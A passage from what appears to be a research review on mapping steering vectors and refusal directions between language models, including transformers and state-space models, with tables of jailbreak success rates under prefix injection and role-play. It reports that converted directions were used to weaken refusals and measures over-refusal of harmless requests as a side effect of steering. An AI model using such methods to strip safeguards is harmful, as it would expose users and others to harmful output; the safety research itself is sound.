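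To test the method, the researchers mapped layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the map on 10 million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. For the chat versions, a third of the data came from real chatbot conversations. The map contains no information about any particular steering vector, so a vector that still works after conversion is fairly good evidence that the models share the concept it represents.

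Their published formula for carrying a steering vector v is Av + p, which would add the same offset p to every converted vector, whatever behaviour the vector was meant to produce. How much harm this does depends on the size of p compared with Av, which the paper doesn't report. The other groups avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues fit a matrix with no offset, and the rotation in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, discussed below, uses centred and rescaled activations.

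Bello and colleagues tested the converted vectors on Gemma-2-9B with 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or accepting correction. They steered the model at a range of strengths, using either its own vector or the converted one, and scored each answer by how strongly the model preferred one choice over the other. The average correlations between the scores under the two vectors ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

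This is weaker evidence than it appears because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, and some questions favour one answer however the model is steered. A converted vector that did nothing could produce a high correlation, especially at low strengths. Correlations with a random vector would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

### Maps between families

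Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so their activations can't be paired token by token. Huang and colleagues paired the activations at the last token of each text, where both models have processed the whole text. They fitted maps from each of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to each of the others.

In the main test, they fitted the map for each concept on the same pairs of contrasting texts that had produced the steering vector, rather than on ordinary text. This makes success almost automatic. A matrix that takes 4,096 numbers as input can usually match a few thousand texts exactly. If it does, it also converts the average difference between the two kinds of text exactly, so the result is the same vector that would be computed directly from the new model. That would happen even if the two models had little else in common.

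Their second test is more informative, because it uses a map fitted on texts about a different concept. The table gives the average probability of the refusing answer. Each range covers the vectors from the two other models:

| Receiving model | No steering | Its own vector | Map fitted on refusal texts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.5–88.6% | 81.8–85.5% |
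| Qwen2 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.0–94.6% | 91.7–92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.6% | 82.5% | 82.3–82.7% | 80.0–84.9% |

When the map was fitted on refusal texts, the converted vectors matched the receiving model's own vectors almost perfectly, as expected from the argument above. Vectors converted with a map fitted on another concept still recovered at least half of the gain in both Llama models, but none of it in Qwen2. Multiplying the vector by a random matrix instead of a fitted one left the probability near 50%.

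For other concepts, the results depended more on which texts were used to make the map. GPT-4o mini rated how much fear the answers expressed on a ten-point scale. Vectors for fear raised this rating by 2.2 to 6.0 points when the map was made from texts about fear. When the map was made from texts about another concept, five of the six vectors changed the rating by less than 0.3 points. The maps seem to generalize only across some concepts, although Huang and colleagues describe them as general.

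The two-choice results are also weak evidence of whether these vectors would work as a defence. When the models wrote free-form answers, each model's own refusal vector slightly lowered the strength of its refusals, as rated by GPT-4o mini. A converted vector can therefore match the original without making the model any safer.

### Matching layers as well as coordinates

Each of these maps connects one layer of the old model to one layer of the new one, so someone has to choose the pair. A common rule is to match relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Bello and colleagues suggested using all of the old model's layers to predict each layer of the new model, but they didn't train such a map because it would have taken too much computing.

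Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, introduced MATCHA, a method that does this. It first blends the old model's layers, using a table of weights with one row for each layer of the new model. A row might take 20% of layer 9, 50% of layer 10 and 30% of layer 11. A small network calculates these weights from the old model's activations, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A second network, shared by all the layers, then converts each blend into the new model's coordinates.

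They trained a map for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about a thousand conversations. To test a map, they converted an activation and checked whether the nearest real activation in the new model came from the same prompt:

| Direction of transfer | Relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Larger to smaller | 75.7% | 84.7% |
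| Smaller to larger | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The improvements were largest between model families, where we have the least reason to expect layers at the same relative depth to correspond. Each new layer drew mainly on several neighbouring old layers, and restricting it to one made the results worse. Maps to and from Gemma were consistently less accurate than the others.

Finding the right prompt is easier than preserving everything a safety module needs, since the topic alone may identify the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues also moved activation probes between models to predict whether a model was about to answer a trivia question incorrectly. The probes' AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither set of probes would be reliable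 in use, although predicting a model's errors is hard for probes in general.

### From a transformer to a state-space model

All the models so far are transformers, which rely on attention. A state-space model uses a running summary of the text, updated with each new token, instead of attention. If refusal depended on attention, a refusal direction from a transformer should not correspond to refusal in a state-space model.

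Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a refusal direction still transfers between a transformer and a state-space model. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through a transformer, either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, and through Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. They then looked for a rotation that aligns the two sets of activations, the same kind of map THESEUS uses for weight updates. They chose a rotation because a more flexible map could construct the new model's refusal direction from unrelated parts of the old one, as can happen in Huang and colleagues' main test.

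To check the rotation, they moved a probe that detects harmful requests from the transformer to Falcon-Mamba. They left out one category of prompts at a time, fitted the probe and the rotation on the rest, and tested on the missing category. The moved probe had an average AUROC of 0.95, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. Both probes also scored lower on the same categories. Their lowest scores were on discrimination, at 0.75 and 0.78.

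When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the moved probe's AUROC fell to 0.33. A score below chance suggests that the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt. If the moved probe still worked, the rotation would capture only the distinction both models make between harmful and harmless prompts. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has over 8 million adjustable angles, so it is more flexible than it sounds. The models' agreement on which categories are difficult is better evidence that they share more than this distinction.

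Bello et al., Huang et al., Sudakov et al. and Bosco et al. also used directions converted from other models to weaken refusals. The effect ranged from partial to about as strong as that of the receiving model's own direction. In Falcon-Mamba, a random direction had almost no effect, which is the best evidence that the converted direction controls refusal in that model.

For safety, the more useful test is whether the converted direction can strengthen refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan used a jailbreak called prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its answer. Amplifying the direction converted from Llama lowered Falcon-Mamba's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.0% to 28.5%, and the one from Mistral lowered it to 29.5%. Falcon-Mamba's own direction lowered it from 98.0% to 5.0% in a similar test. The recovery fraction for the Llama direction is therefore roughly 0.74. That is good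 for a transfer between architectures, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

A vector converted in the opposite direction, from Falcon-Mamba to a transformer, provided little defence. The researchers attribute this to adding the vector to the residual stream. That explanation is doubtful, because in another of their experiments it hardly mattered where the vector was added.

### Where to compute the direction

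That other experiment compared two places to compute a refusal direction. One is the residual stream. The other is what the paper calls the write site, where a layer's new output appears just before the model adds it to the residual stream. In a transformer the write site is the output of attention, and in Falcon-Mamba it is the output of the whole block. The ASRs under prefix injection, with the same size of push in every row, were:

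| Direction computed at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The 100% figure overstates how often the model gave useful harmful answers, because most of its output had broken down into repetitive text that the judge still counted as harmful. Directions from the residual stream can still be useful, as Arditi and colleagues' were. Bosco and Srinivasan found that such directions can also work as a defence, but only in a narrow range of low steering strengths.

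### Porting the method to a new architecture

The paper's recipe for a new architecture doesn't move a vector at all. The operator computes a new direction, in five steps:

1. Find the write site.
2. Test probes on held-out prompts and choose the layers where they best separate harmful from harmless.
3. At those layers, train a detector for harmful prompts and compute the refusal direction.
4. Increase the strength and keep the largest value at which the model still writes coherent text.
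5. In use, score each prompt once. If the detector flags it, add the direction throughout the answer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

Following this recipe, with each model's own direction, Bosco and Srinivasan lowered the ASR under prefix injection in four kinds of architecture:

| Model | Architecture | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
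| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid of attention and state-space | 31.7% | 0.0% or 5.0%, depending on the write site |

Other attacks were harder to stop. When the prompt asked Falcon-Mamba to play a character, the defence reduced the ASR only from 81.5% to 30.0%. On Mistral, it raised the ASR for the same attack from 63.5% to 78.0%.

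Much of the recipe has to be recalibrated for each model, even within one architecture. On Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, the layers and strength chosen for the first model steered too strongly. The layers had to be chosen using a different ranking, and models that already refuse more reliably generally need a smaller strength. The detector also has to be trained on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Without these examples, some detectors reacted to the style and flagged every such prompt. Adding them didn't fix this for one of Zamba2's two write sites. On RWKV-6, one well-known jailbreak evaded the detector completely.

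Steering also works only on a model that has already learned to refuse, because here, as with SPECTRA's edits, it can only strengthen an existing tendency. Codestral-Mamba, a programming model with little safety training, separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in its activations. But no steering strength made it refuse, and high strengths only made its text incoherent.

The detector accounts for most of the practical benefit. Adding Falcon-Mamba's direction to every prompt stopped as many attacks as adding it only to prompts the detector flagged, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 12%. A simpler system, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector flags a prompt, was just as safe. On a harder set of harmless requests, the undefended model refused 32.5%, the steered model 46.3% and the simpler system 47.5%. An operator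 who only wants to block attacks therefore gains nothing from the steering vector.

A converted direction may be more useful as a detector. Bosco and Srinivasan used 4 to 64 labelled prompts either to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba or to compute a new direction in Falcon-Mamba. They tested both directions on a category of harm that was missing from those prompts. At a 5% false alarm rate, the converted direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one detected 62.8%. Llama's direction came from many more labelled prompts, so the converted one was based on more kinds of harm. It had no advantage on categories that the Falcon-Mamba prompts already covered.

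### Evidence that models share little

A 2026 study posted on a research forum by a newcomer to the field, working alone, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. It compared Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 ordinary texts. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares models without having to match their coordinates. CKA measures how similar the texts' activations are to one another within each model, then scores how closely those similarities match between two models, from 0 to 1. The study used a corrected version that excludes each text's similarity to itself, which would otherwise inflate the score.

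Between models from different families, the highest score for any pair of layers was about 0.2, and the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. None of 500 random shufflings of the texts scored as high, so this was more than chance. Within the Llama family, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.91 and averaged 0.61. The 0.91 came from the earliest layers, which have hardly processed the text, but the final layers still scored 0.89.

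Probes also transferred better within a model family than across families. A probe for sports news was 97% accurate after being moved from the smaller Llama to the larger one, compared with 98.6% for a probe built for the larger model. Its accuracy was 71% when transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Between those two models, a probe for toxic text was 64% accurate, and one for sentiment did no better than chance (50%).

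The contrast may come more from shared ancestry than from family. Meta made both of these small Llama models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training the results further. Two Llama models without a common ancestor might score much lower, as Huang and colleagues' failed copies between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 suggest. The study also moved probes between only one pair of models from different families.

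Further evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from unrelated data. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by a model that prefers owls. The trait transfers mainly when both models started from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the trait acts like a steering vector in the first model, that this vector leaves traces in the numbers, and that the second model learns a similar vector from them.

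To find out why this fails between different models, they computed vectors for four animal preferences and six emotions in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They steered each model with its own vector and measured how much better it then predicted text written by a model with the same trait:

relative reduction = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / (loss without steering)

Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences, and neither better nor worse at predicting Qwen's ordinary answers. With two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering helped each predict the other's text in every test. Blank and colleagues conclude that some of a steering vector's effects would appear in any model, while others are specific to one model.

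This experiment never moves a vector between models, so it doesn't contradict the results from maps. Even if a map could convert perfectly between Qwen's and OLMo's representations of happiness, OLMo steered toward happiness might not write numbers the way Qwen does under the same steering. The lack of any effect on ordinary answers is more of a problem for the idea of shared concepts, since steering OLMo toward happiness should presumably make it better at predicting cheerful text.

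### Why the results disagree

Model size is the most obvious difference between the studies, but size alone is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Larger models may learn more similar representations, and the forum study used models of at most 3 billion parameters, while Huang, Bosco and their coauthors mostly used models of 7 or 8 billion. However, Blank and colleagues found little sharing between two 7-billion-parameter models, and Sudakov and colleagues found fairly accurate maps between families with models as small as 1 billion.

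The choice of concept probably matters more. Harmfulness is a broad concept, and developers train nearly every chat model to respond differently to harmful requests. Models share no such training on sentiment, fear or a fondness for owls. The forum study partly fits this pattern, because the broad topic of a text transferred better between families than its sentiment. But toxicity didn't transfer well, although the pattern suggests it should have. Steering vectors for reasoning skills often lost more than half of their effect even within one lineage.

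The measures also answer different questions. CKA covers everything that varies between ordinary texts, while a refusal vector needs only one direction to correspond. Suppose each model's activations vary equally along ten directions, and the two models agree perfectly on one of them and not at all on the other nine. Their CKA is

0.1² / (10 × 0.1²) = 0.1

Two models could share a refusal direction even if their CKA were only 0.2, a score that would suggest weak sharing. A steering vector along that common direction would still transfer perfectly between them.

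A high cosine after conversion can also be misleading, because it can come from the map itself. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their more flexible map could turn even a random direction into one with a cosine of 0.52 to the new model's refusal direction. Without any map, the transformer's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.01 with Falcon-Mamba's. Only a test of the model's behaviour shows whether the vector works.

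The texts used to fit the map may be the most important difference. The maps that performed best between families were fitted on texts about the concept being transferred or on harmful and harmless prompts, while the forum study's main results came from maps fitted on ordinary text. But when its author fitted maps on the probes' own tasks, transfer from Gemma to Qwen got worse for both topic and toxicity, so this explanation is also incomplete. A fairer test of a converted refusal direction would use a map fitted on ordinary text between two large chat models from different families. Bello and colleagues used ordinary text but stayed within Gemma, and Bosco and Srinivasan crossed architectures but fitted their maps on the same distinction they wanted to transfer.
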